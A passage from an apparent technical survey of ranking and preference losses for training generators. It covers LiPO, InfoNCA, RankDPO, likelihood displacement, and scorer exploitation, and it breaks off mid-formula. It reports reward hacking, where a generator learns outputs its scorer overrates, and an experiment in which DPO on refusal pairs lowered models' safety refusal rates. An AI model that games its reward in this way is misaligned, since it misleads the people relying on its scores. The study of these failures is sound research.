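| Logistic, all pairs | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| Softmax | 75.40 | 58.60 | 73.21 | 28.87 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

Plackett-Luce did no better than the logistic loss, so treating the list as a whole did not improve results by itself. LiPO-λ did best everywhere, though its lead on summaries according to the judge was about the size of the margin of error. The difference was clearer among human raters, who picked LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, the logistic loss's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%. On dialogue the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter generator, LiPO-λ still led by about one point according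 to the judge.

### Matching likelihoods to a softmax of the scores

Another approach turns the scores into target probabilities. Chen, He and colleagues, in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, define

$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{f(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(y_j)}}, \qquad L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i.$$

The target $q$ is a softmax of the scores, $p$ is the same function of the generator's log-ratios, and the loss, called InfoNCA, is smallest when they match. The temperature α determines how strongly the target favours the best candidate:

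| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator now | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Target, α = 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Target, α = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Target, α = 0.1, B scores 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The push on each candidate is $q_i - p_i$, which reaches zero once the gaps in $f$ equal the score gaps divided by α. The Plackett-Luce loss, in contrast, can always fall further if the gaps widen. As α approaches zero, the target puts all its weight on the best candidate, and with two candidates the loss becomes the DPO loss. A related method, NCA, uses the same target weights but applies a separate binary classification loss to each response, so it constrains the value of each log-ratio as well as the differences between them.

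Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 has rated four responses to each prompt from 0 to 10. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 also rates the answers, DPO with one pair per prompt scored 7.34, InfoNCA 7.63 and NCA 7.52. This test favours methods that follow GPT-4's ratings closely. In direct comparisons, people preferred InfoNCA to DPO 56.9% of the time and NCA 59.4%. But they also preferred a version of DPO trained on three pairs per prompt to the one-pair version, 58.1% of the time, so much of the gain may have come from using more of the responses. (On MT-Bench that version scored only 7.22.)

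*LIRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also takes a softmax of the scores, but uses the results as rewards and maximises their average under $p$. It computes $p$ from plain log-likelihoods divided by a temperature, instead of log-ratios. This makes it a form of the minimum risk training described earlier. Since only the average counts, the best solution within the set is to give the top candidate all the probability, however narrow its lead. Zhu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way and report higher win rates than DPO on dialogue.

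Softmax matching did badly in the LiPO experiments, which seems to contradict the InfoNCA results. One reason may be that LiPO tested a version that divided each score by the sum of the scores, with no temperature. The best of eight responses could then receive at most about a quarter of the target probability, whereas it can receive nearly all of it with a low temperature α.

### What ranks protect against and what they discard

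A loss that uses only ranks gives the same gradient after any increasing rescaling of the scores. But with InfoNCA at α = 1, multiplying the scores by ten would raise A's target from 0.45 to 0.95, so α has to be tuned again when switching to a scorer with a different scale.

Standardising the scores within each set, as GRPO does, removes differences in units but doesn't protect against outliers. In the example, standardising puts A 1.05 standard deviations ahead of B. If the scorer malfunctions and gives C −20 instead of 0.2, A's lead over B shrinks to 0.03 standard deviations, although their scores haven't changed. The ranking stays the same because C was already third.

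The drawback of this protection is that narrow and wide gaps count equally. With the scoring noise assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 0.1), the top two candidates in the list (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) come out in the wrong order about 47% of the time, while the order of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) is almost certainly right. Gap sizes also matter when one candidate scores far from the rest. If three programs pass ten, nine and none of ten tests, the generator should mainly learn to avoid the third, but the ranks 1, 2, 3 do not show that it is much worse than the other two.

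The size of a score gap is most useful when it means the same thing from one input to the next. This is plausible for counts of passed tests but less so for a language model's marks out of ten, where the step from 6 to 7 may not equal the step from 8 to 9. Some scorers, such as a model that returns only a sorted list, provide no gap sizes.

A compromise is to use the gap but limit its influence. Meng (2026), in *Physio-DPO*, did this for a 6.4-billion-parameter protein generator. The training data were about 900,000 pairs of protein sequences, which a folding program and the Rosetta energy function had scored for stability. Each pair's DPO loss is multiplied by a weight proportional to

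$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta - 50}{10}\right),$$

where δ is the energy gap. A gap of 20 gets a weight of 0.05, a gap of 80 gets 0.95, and a gap of 500 gets barely more than that. Foldability below is the share of 30,000 generated sequences for which the folding program was confident of its predicted structure. Structural error is in ångströms:

| Training | Foldability | Structural error |
|---|---|---|
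| DPO, equal weights | 83.6% | 1.82 |
| Weight proportional to the gap | 89.1% | 1.45 |
| Sigmoid weight | 92.8% | 1.28 |
| Sigmoid weight, random worse sequences | 76.5% | 2.12 |

Using the score gaps improved the results, and limiting the gaps improved them further. Meng attributes the weaker result with proportional weights to extreme gaps. The choice of candidates mattered more than the weighting. In every row but the last, the worse sequences looked foldable but were unstable. Replacing them with random sequences, as in the last row, hurt the results more than removing the weights did. All these measures are computational and resemble the scores used for training.

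### Two experiments with images

Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, built a ranked dataset without human annotators. Four image generators each produced a picture for each of 58,000 prompts, and five reward models compared the pictures. A picture's score was the share of these comparisons it won. Counting wins is another compromise, because it removes each reward model's scale but still separates a clear winner from a marginal one. Karthik and colleagues put the dataset's cost at about $200, compared with $50,000 for a human-labelled dataset of similar size.

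Their loss, RankDPO, applies the weights from LiPO-λ to DPO, except that the positions come from the reward models' ranking instead of the generator's. The table shows results for the generator SDXL on long prompts, with two automatic measures of how well the images follow the prompt:

| Training | DSG | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 |
| Imitating the preferred images | 76.56 | 85.45 |
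| DPO | 78.84 | 86.27 |
| DPO weighted by score only | 79.15 | 87.43 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 87.52 |

Plain DPO on the same data achieved 91% of RankDPO's gain on DSG and 61% of its gain on VQAScore. Most of the rest came from weighting by score, and the discount for position added very little. On DSG, the labels mattered more than these changes to the loss. DPO scored 75.66 with random labels, 78.04 with labels from one reward model and 78.84 with labels from all five.

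Diffusion LAIR, by Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, uses the scores themselves. For a list of $N$ images it computes $w_i$, the softmax of the scores minus $1/N$, so that images scoring well relative to the others get positive weights and the rest negative ones. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_i w_i f_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i f_i^2,$$

where $f_i$, which stands in for the log-ratio, is how much better the generator removes noise from image $i$ than the reference model does. The squared term stops $f_i$ from growing forever, and the minimum is at $f_i = N w_i / 2\lambda$.

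Wang and colleagues then removed information from the scores to see what was lost. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on lists of up to 30 images scored by PickScore, and used ImageReward as an independent check:

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.243 | 0.165 |
| RankDPO (their own implementation) | 21.642 | 0.398 |
| LAIR, ranks only | 21.726 | 0.579 |
| LAIR, best image only | 21.935 | 0.780 |
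| LAIR, full scores | 21.992 | 0.811 |

Knowing which image was best gave most of the benefit, and the full scores added a little. Ranks did worse than either, even though they also identify the best image. Full scores with substantial random noise still reached 0.699 on ImageReward, well above the noise-free ranks.

In this experiment, the rank version replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers. In a list of 30, the runner-up then gets half the softmax share of the winner, whether it is nearly as good or far worse. The experiment therefore shows that evenly spaced scores are a poor substitute for real ones, but it doesn't show that ranks are inferior in general. The length of the list made little difference. On a sample of 100 prompts, lists of two reached 21.886 on PickScore and lists of 30 reached 21.950.

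### How much the choice of loss matters

The recommender system ReAlign combines two of the approaches above. Its reward model scores a pool of alternative lists of items for the same user. One loss matches the generator's likelihoods to a softmax of the standardised scores. The other is PRO's, modified so that wider score gaps produce sharper contrasts. Yan and Li tested the parts on KuaiRand, a dataset from a short-video app, and measured NDCG, which is DCG scaled so that a perfect ranking gets 1:

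| Training | NDCG |
|---|---|
| Imitating past lists only | 0.8305 |
| Adding both losses | 0.8551 |
| Adding softmax matching only | 0.8544 |
| Adding the PRO-style loss only | 0.8530 |
| Adding both losses, with raw scores | 0.8527 |

Training on the reward model's scores raised the result by 0.0246, while dropping either loss lowered it by at most 0.0021. Leaving the scores unstandardised lowered it slightly more than dropping a loss did, which fits the earlier point about units. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

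*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) has the broadest comparison, with six objectives tested on nine datasets of personalised writing, such as headlines in a particular journalist's style. The objectives were plain regression on the scores, two pairwise losses, Plackett-Luce, softmax matching and LambdaRank, the ancestor of LiPO-λ. No objective was consistently best. Plackett-Luce was best on three datasets, the pairwise losses on four, and regression and softmax matching on one each, while LambdaRank came last on four. On every dataset, the best and worst objectives differed by at most 0.012 in ROUGE-L, measured against the user's own text.

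However, Ma and colleagues kept a seven-billion-parameter generator frozen and trained a separate ranker, with 2.8 million parameters, to choose among 64 finished candidates. Their result may not carry over to training a generator. Regression did about as well as the other objectives for the ranker, but when Liu and colleagues used it to train a generator, the judge's win rate on summaries was 39.94%, compared with 67.09% for the logistic loss. A ranker's scores only have to put the right candidate first, whereas a generator's log-likelihoods also determine what it writes, so two losses that order the candidates equally well can still lead to different text.

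## What a correct ordering leaves undetermined

The hinge and logistic losses depend only on the gap between two log-likelihoods, so training can reduce them without making the better candidate more likely. Suppose the better candidate's log-likelihood falls from −1.2 to −5 and the worse one's falls from −1.0 to −9. This corrects their order and, with a margin of 0.1, reduces the hinge loss from 0.3 to zero and the logistic loss from 0.80 to 0.02. But if these log-likelihoods are plain sums of log-probabilities, the candidates' combined probability has fallen from 0.67 to less than 0.01, and the lost probability has gone to outputs that the scorer never graded.

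Adding the same constant to both candidates' log-likelihoods leaves the ranking loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. DPO's reference model doesn't remove it, because the model only subtracts a fixed number from each log-likelihood. Once the gap between the two is wide, the gradient is close to zero, so the loss does little to raise them if both have fallen.

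### How the better candidate loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls but the preferred responses also become less likely. This can't happen if training moves each word's logit separately. In the earlier example, raising the logit of "close" and lowering that of "demolish" made "close" more probable. But in a real network the logits share parameters. Each word has its own vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector and the network's hidden vector for the current position. Changing the hidden vector therefore changes every word's logit.

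Suppose, for illustration, that these vectors have a single coordinate, which measures how negative a word is. The preferred answer is "No" and the dispreferred one is "Never". To widen the gap in favour of "No", training has to lower the hidden value, because raising it would help "Never" even more. The table shows what happens when the hidden value falls from 0.5 to −0.5:

| Word | Its vector | Probability before | Probability after |
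|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Never | 2 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Yes | −1 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

"No" now ranks above "Never", matching the scorer's ordering, but the most likely answer is "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, and training also adjusts the words' own vectors, which helps the preferred word, so displacement is possible but not inevitable.

Razin and colleagues produced it in small language models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model answered with one word whether it agreed. They first trained the models to give the preferred word, then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

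| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The largest drop in the table, in the last row, was harmless because the probability moved to the same answer with different capitalization or a leading space. The harmful cases involved two words with similar meanings.

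For longer outputs, the same reasoning applies to gradients. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. A small training step moves the parameters in the direction $g^+ - g^-$, so the better candidate's log-likelihood changes in proportion to

$$g^+ \cdot (g^+ - g^-) = \|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-.$$

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive this for DPO in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*. The better candidate's probability falls when the second term exceeds the first, which requires $g^-$ to be longer than $g^+$ and point in a similar direction. As before, the candidates' shared opening words cancel, so only the remaining words contribute to the step.

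Razin and colleagues turned a similar calculation into a test that needs no training. They add up the hidden vectors along each response, giving $H^+$ and $H^-$, and compute

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2.$$

A high score predicts displacement. The preference pairs in UltraFeedback were sorted by this score, and a separate model was trained on each of five groups of 512 pairs taken from different points on the scale. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, while in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so displacement depends on how similar the two responses are inside the model rather than in wording.

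### Where the lost probability goes

Lowering one option's logit in a softmax while leaving the others unchanged raises the other options' probabilities in proportion to their current values, so the most likely of them gains most. Jian and colleagues argue that this also holds for whole outputs, so that probability moves mainly to whatever was already most likely under the generator. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on five correct and five incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving out its most likely output. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted output gained as well. One question and one small model can't establish a general rule, but the result shows that an output can gain probability from training without appearing in any pair.

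The same process can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses per unsafe request. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, although no label favoured complying over refusing. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the preferred one, which made compliant responses more likely.

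The model in this experiment was trained on rankings from an automatic scorer, a setup in which near-identical candidates are common. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rate fell again when more pairs were kept.

Displacement is usually less dramatic. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that in this setting the probability mostly goes to acceptable outputs. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* offers a reason. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probabilities of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the most affected token in a response typically fell by about 10, which cut its probability to less than one twenty-thousandth of what it had been. Suppressing one word makes that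 exact response very unlikely, but the generator can still write a nearly identical response that uses a different word there.

### The dispute over the cause

Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to the similarity of the pair, and Jian and colleagues attribute it to the sizes and directions of the gradients. The two accounts are more similar than they seem. Jian and colleagues object that Razin and colleagues' theory assumes single-token outputs, but Razin and colleagues also extended it to longer ones. Their stronger simplification is to assume that training can adjust each hidden vector freely.

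Guo and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the loss. They show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible pairs, has the same gradient as a sum of two parts. One part raises or lowers each output's probability according to how often it beats its rivals. The other compares every pair of outputs and penalises any change in their relative probability from the reference model. When applied to all outputs, this penalty is zero only if the generator equals the reference model, so it fixes the level of the probabilities. In practice, DPO computes the penalty only for the labelled pairs, so the probabilities of both candidates can again shift together.

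*Normalized Rewards* also attributes this to a missing constraint. DPO's derivation cancels the factor $Z(x)$ that makes probabilities sum to one, so the loss has no term for the total probability of the pair.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL divergence. An output whose probability is $t$ times its reference value contributes to the KL penalty in proportion to $t \log t$. The penalty summed over all outputs is lowest when every $t$ is 1, but $t \log t$ on its own is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. They prove that DPO's loss fits a version of the optimization problem in which the penalty covers only the labelled outputs. If some unlabelled output has at least as high a reward, the best solution to that version reduces every labelled output to at most about 37% of its reference probability.

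The loss allows displacement but can't be its whole cause, because the same loss raised the probability of the preferred responses in pairs with low CHES scores. The gradient accounts explain which pairs are affected, but they describe small training steps rather than where training ends. Even with the worst pairs removed, the loss still allows displacement.

Reports of displacement also measure different things. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in models that combine images and text, DPO lowered the preferred answer's reward to about +2 and the dispreferred answer's to −25. If these rewards are DPO's usual log-ratios, the positive value means that the preferred answer was still more likely than under the reference model. Its reward had fallen from an earlier peak, which is not displacement as Razin and colleagues defined it.

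### Cross-entropy and KL penalties

The simplest remedy adds a regularisation term that depends on an absolute probability. Cross-entropy on a reference output, the same loss as in maximum-likelihood training, rises whenever the reference becomes less likely. A KL penalty asks for less. At each position in the reference output, it compares the generator's next-token probabilities with those from before ranking training:

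$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big).$$

Cross-entropy moves the generator towards the reference output, while the KL penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Neither acts on the candidates directly, but both can change the candidates' probabilities because the generator uses the same parameters for the candidates and the reference output, which are often similar.

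For BRIO, Liu and colleagues varied γ, the weight of the ranking loss relative to cross-entropy. The ROUGE-1 scores on CNN/DailyMail were:

| Weight γ | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1000 | 46.83 |

Increasing the weight on the ranking loss helped up to a weight of 100. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained with the ranking loss alone can no longer generate. The score of 47.28 they report for this model comes from using it to choose among summaries that BART had written. Their explanation for the failure is that a ranking loss on whole sequences doesn't control how probability is spread over the tokens. In a 50-token summary, for example, a lead of 0.1 in average log-probability can come from small changes in every token or from a change of 5 in one token. The model generates one token at a time, so it needs sensible probabilities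 at every step.

At a weight of 1000 the generator still beat BART easily, so a very small share of cross-entropy was enough to keep it working. Some loss of confidence was useful. Liu and colleagues compared each model's average token probability with the share of its tokens that matched the reference summary. BART's average probability was 0.74 with 37% of tokens matching, and BRIO's was 0.67 with 43% matching.

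Zhao and colleagues found a much milder effect. Their ranking method, SLiC, improved average ROUGE by 3.48% without regularisation, 4.06% with cross-entropy and 4.09% with the KL penalty. The unregularised model kept about 85% of the gain and could evidently still write summaries.

The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the lead each loss requires. SLiC's rank loss requires one fixed margin between summed log-likelihoods, whereas BRIO's margin grows with the difference in rank and applies to length-normalised values. For two 60-token summaries, a lead of 0.1 in the average log-likelihood equals a lead of 6 in the sum, which makes one summary about 400 times as likely as the other. Requiring a larger lead changes the generator more, which creates more opportunity to damage it. The two methods also used different models and training settings, and neither paper varied these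 factors one at a time, so this explanation is untested.

For DPO, the evidence on cross-entropy is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that adding it prevented the fall in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusals further. *Normalized Rewards* compared it with a penalty that keeps the pair's total probability constant:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar p_\theta(y^+) + \bar p_\theta(y^-)}{\bar p_{\text{ref}}(y^+) + \bar p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)^2.$$

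Here $\bar p$ is a probability adjusted for length. The better response can gain what the worse one loses, but the two can't sink together without a cost. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, in brackets, the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.17 | 18.84 | 4.50 |
| DPO | 23.66 (−2.80) | 21.72 (−3.25) | 8.96 (−1.58) |
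| DPO with cross-entropy | 20.11 (+3.88) | 4.12 (+0.53) | 2.69 (−4.89) |
| DPO with constant total | 25.48 (−0.98) | 24.97 (+3.04) | 9.88 (+0.72) |

The constant-total penalty improved on plain DPO in every column. Cross-entropy gave the best test results on Mistral, but on Llama it cut the win rate from 18.84 to 4.12, a drop so large that poor settings may be partly responsible. The constant-total penalty was less reliable with SimPO, the variant without a reference model, where it slightly lowered the win rate on Mistral and Llama.

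### Changing the loss itself

Guo and colleagues restore the missing part of DPO's penalty. Comparing all possible outputs is impossible, so they group all unlabelled outputs into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus that of the labelled outputs. At the optimum, if one exists, the ratio of an output's probability to its reference probability is the same value, $C$, for all unlabelled outputs. The ratio is higher than $C$ for preferred outputs and lower for dispreferred ones. With a single pair, the preferred output's probability must therefore rise above its reference value. If its ratio were 1 or less, all the other ratios would be below 1, and the probabilities couldn't sum to one. The method controls the total probability of the unlabelled outputs, but not how probability moves among them. Guo and colleagues report results comparable to DPO's or better.

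Pipano and colleagues replace $t \log t$ with a function whose lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above, and call such functions displacement-resistant. Their choice, $(\log t)^2/2$, replaces each log-ratio $\log t$ in DPO's loss with $(\log t)/t$. An output at a tenth of its reference probability then contributes −23 instead of −2.3. To contribute −23 under DPO, it would have to fall to a ten-billionth of its reference probability. The new loss, SquaredPO, can therefore produce a wide gap with a much smaller fall in probability.

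They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model's summaries:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline but hardly improved on the original model. Preferred summaries still lost probability, though less than with DPO. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

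Jian and colleagues penalise any excess in the length of the gradient $g^-$ over that of $g^+$, because the better candidate's likelihood can fall only if $g^-$ is longer. They combine this penalty with maximum-likelihood training. Chen and colleagues object to filtering out similar pairs because these may still contain useful information. Their zeroth-order method, ComPO, keeps the pairs, and its comparison test doesn't count a change as progress if it lowers the likelihood of both responses.

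### When the order stays wrong

Training can also fail to produce the intended order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a likelihood as the other. Most of the preference-tuned models it tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four models scored 40% to 42% with summed log-probabilities and 53% or 54% with averaged ones. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which partly explains the low scores with sums.

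The paper also calculated what perfect training would achieve. If a share $a$ of raters prefers $y^+$, the ideal DPO model satisfies

$$\frac{p^*(y^+)}{p^*(y^-)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1 and 60% agreement, the last factor is about 58. The ideal model would therefore correct the order unless the reference model had made the wrong response more than about 58 times as likely as the right one. Ideal accuracy on AlpacaFarm ranged from 67% to 100% depending on the model and β, far above what the models achieved.

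The explanation lies in DPO's starting point, a loss of 0.69 for every pair, right or wrong. If the reference model gives the wrong response a lead of $c$ in log-likelihood, the order becomes right only when the loss has fallen to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. For β = 0.1:

| Wrong response's lead, $c$ | Loss at which the order becomes right | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
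| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A lead of 50 is plausible when log-probabilities are summed over long responses. By the time DPO has nearly removed such a lead, the gradient on that pair has almost vanished. Training can still lower the average loss by widening gaps that were already correct, and this is mostly what happened in experiments with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ordered wrongly.

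Not every ranking loss has this weakness. BRIO's hinge loss, which has no reference model and doesn't weaken before the order is right, taught the model to order most best-and-worst pairs correctly, though these pairs were easier than typical human preferences. Later figures for DPO also look better when measured by its own log-ratio instead of the raw likelihood. In *Normalized Rewards*, DPO models ordered between 71% and 81% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly by a length-adjusted version of the log-ratio. These figures don't refute the earlier finding, because a generator produces text according to its likelihoods, not its log-ratios.

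A better ranking also does not guarantee better text. Early in DPO training, Pythia 2.8B's ranking accuracy and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. Once the model's parameters had moved far enough from those of the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

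## How a generator learns to exploit its scorer

A generator can learn its scorer's ordering perfectly and still get worse, because the scorer makes mistakes. In scorer exploitation, also called reward hacking, the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. This can happen without any intent on the generator's part, because training favours outputs that score well, including some that do so only because the scorer overrates them.

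### Why selection favours errors

Write an output's score as its true quality plus an error:

$$s(y) = q(y) + \eta(y).$$

Even if the scorer's errors average zero over all outputs, they are positive on average among the outputs it scores highest. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The highest-scored of 16 candidates then scores 1.97 above the mean on average, of which 1.58 is quality and 0.39 is error. A perfect scorer would pick a candidate with quality 1.77 above the mean on average, so the noisy scorer still achieves most of the possible gain in quality.

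Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error both average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}.$$

In the example, the fraction is 0.8 at every score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. This kind of noise makes selection less effective, but it can't make the outputs worse as selection gets stricter.

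A wider search can lower quality if the scorer's largest errors are on bad outputs. Suppose one output in 1,000 is terrible but contains a phrase that the scorer overrates so much that the output beats all others. Such an output will appear, and win, in 1.6% of sets of 16 candidates and 63% of sets of 1,000. Gao and colleagues think a related problem caused most of the drops in quality they measured: optimisation moves towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are less reliable. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length stops helping.

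### How training amplifies an error

The derivation of DPO started from the best possible generator for an objective that rewards high scores and penalises distance from the reference model. With the score split into quality and error, that generator is

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{q(y)/\beta}\; e^{\eta(y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor is the effect of the error alone. If two outputs are equally good, but the scorer rates one correctly and overrates the other by 0.3, the error multiplies the overrated output's odds by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by $e^{3}$, or about 20.

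Real differences in quality get the same amplification, so lowering β often helps before it does harm. For illustration, suppose a generator can write only three outputs about the bridge repairs. An accurate summary has a quality of 0.8 and a vague one 0.5, and the scorer rates both correctly. A string of stock phrases has a quality of 0, but the scorer gives it 1. The table shows the best possible generator at each β:

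| β | Accurate | Vague | Stock phrases | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.877 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.842 | 0.005 | 0.153 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The score rises at every step, but quality rises at first and then collapses. The scorer's average error on the reference model's outputs was only 0.001, so checking a sample of ordinary outputs would have given little warning.

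Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive exactly how much true quality is lost. They compare the best generator for the flawed scorer with the best generator for a perfect one. The difference in average quality is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(q,\; \frac{e^{q/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{q/\beta}]}\left(1 - \frac{e^{\eta/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{*}[e^{\eta/\beta}]}\right)\right).$$

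The covariance is taken over the reference model's outputs, and $\mathbb{E}_*$ is an average over the outputs of the best generator for the perfect scorer. The error appears only in the ratio of $e^{\eta/\beta}$ to its average. If the scorer overrates every output for an input by the same amount, that ratio is 1 and the error does no harm, so only errors that differ between outputs for the same input matter.

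The reweighting grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss this way too, but the loss can't exceed the range of true quality, which is 0.8 in the toy example. They also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the scorer's typical error on the reference model's outputs. For scores between −1 and 1, the worst-case constant at β = 0.1 is nearly five billion, so a small typical error guarantees almost nothing when β is small.

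These results are theoretical, and the paper's experiments do not cover exploitation. The experiments do show that PPO, GRPO and DPO all score well below the best possible at a given KL divergence. The formula describes the optimum, so a real training run may exploit its scorer less than the formula predicts, or in a different way.

### Overoptimisation curves

The rise and fall in the table resembles what Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Having people judge every output would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised against a small model and tracked the large model's score.

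They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the true scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

Here $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the gains are lost. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

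Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and more training comparisons also reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator started out better and gained less, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance as a smaller one's.

Neither method uses a ranking loss. The nearest evidence on ranking losses comes from a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues on DPO and similar methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that these methods deteriorate in a similar way at high KL divergence, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data, although they train no separate reward model. The cause is harder to identify than in the 2022 experiments. The preference labels contain errors, but quality could decline even with perfect labels,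 because a DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair lose probability, as the previous section described.

In later work, Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Khalaf and colleagues that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished outputs. They also describe experiments on reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. These models did better than answer-only ones on validation tests, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when the models were used to train a generator.

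Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward is at most

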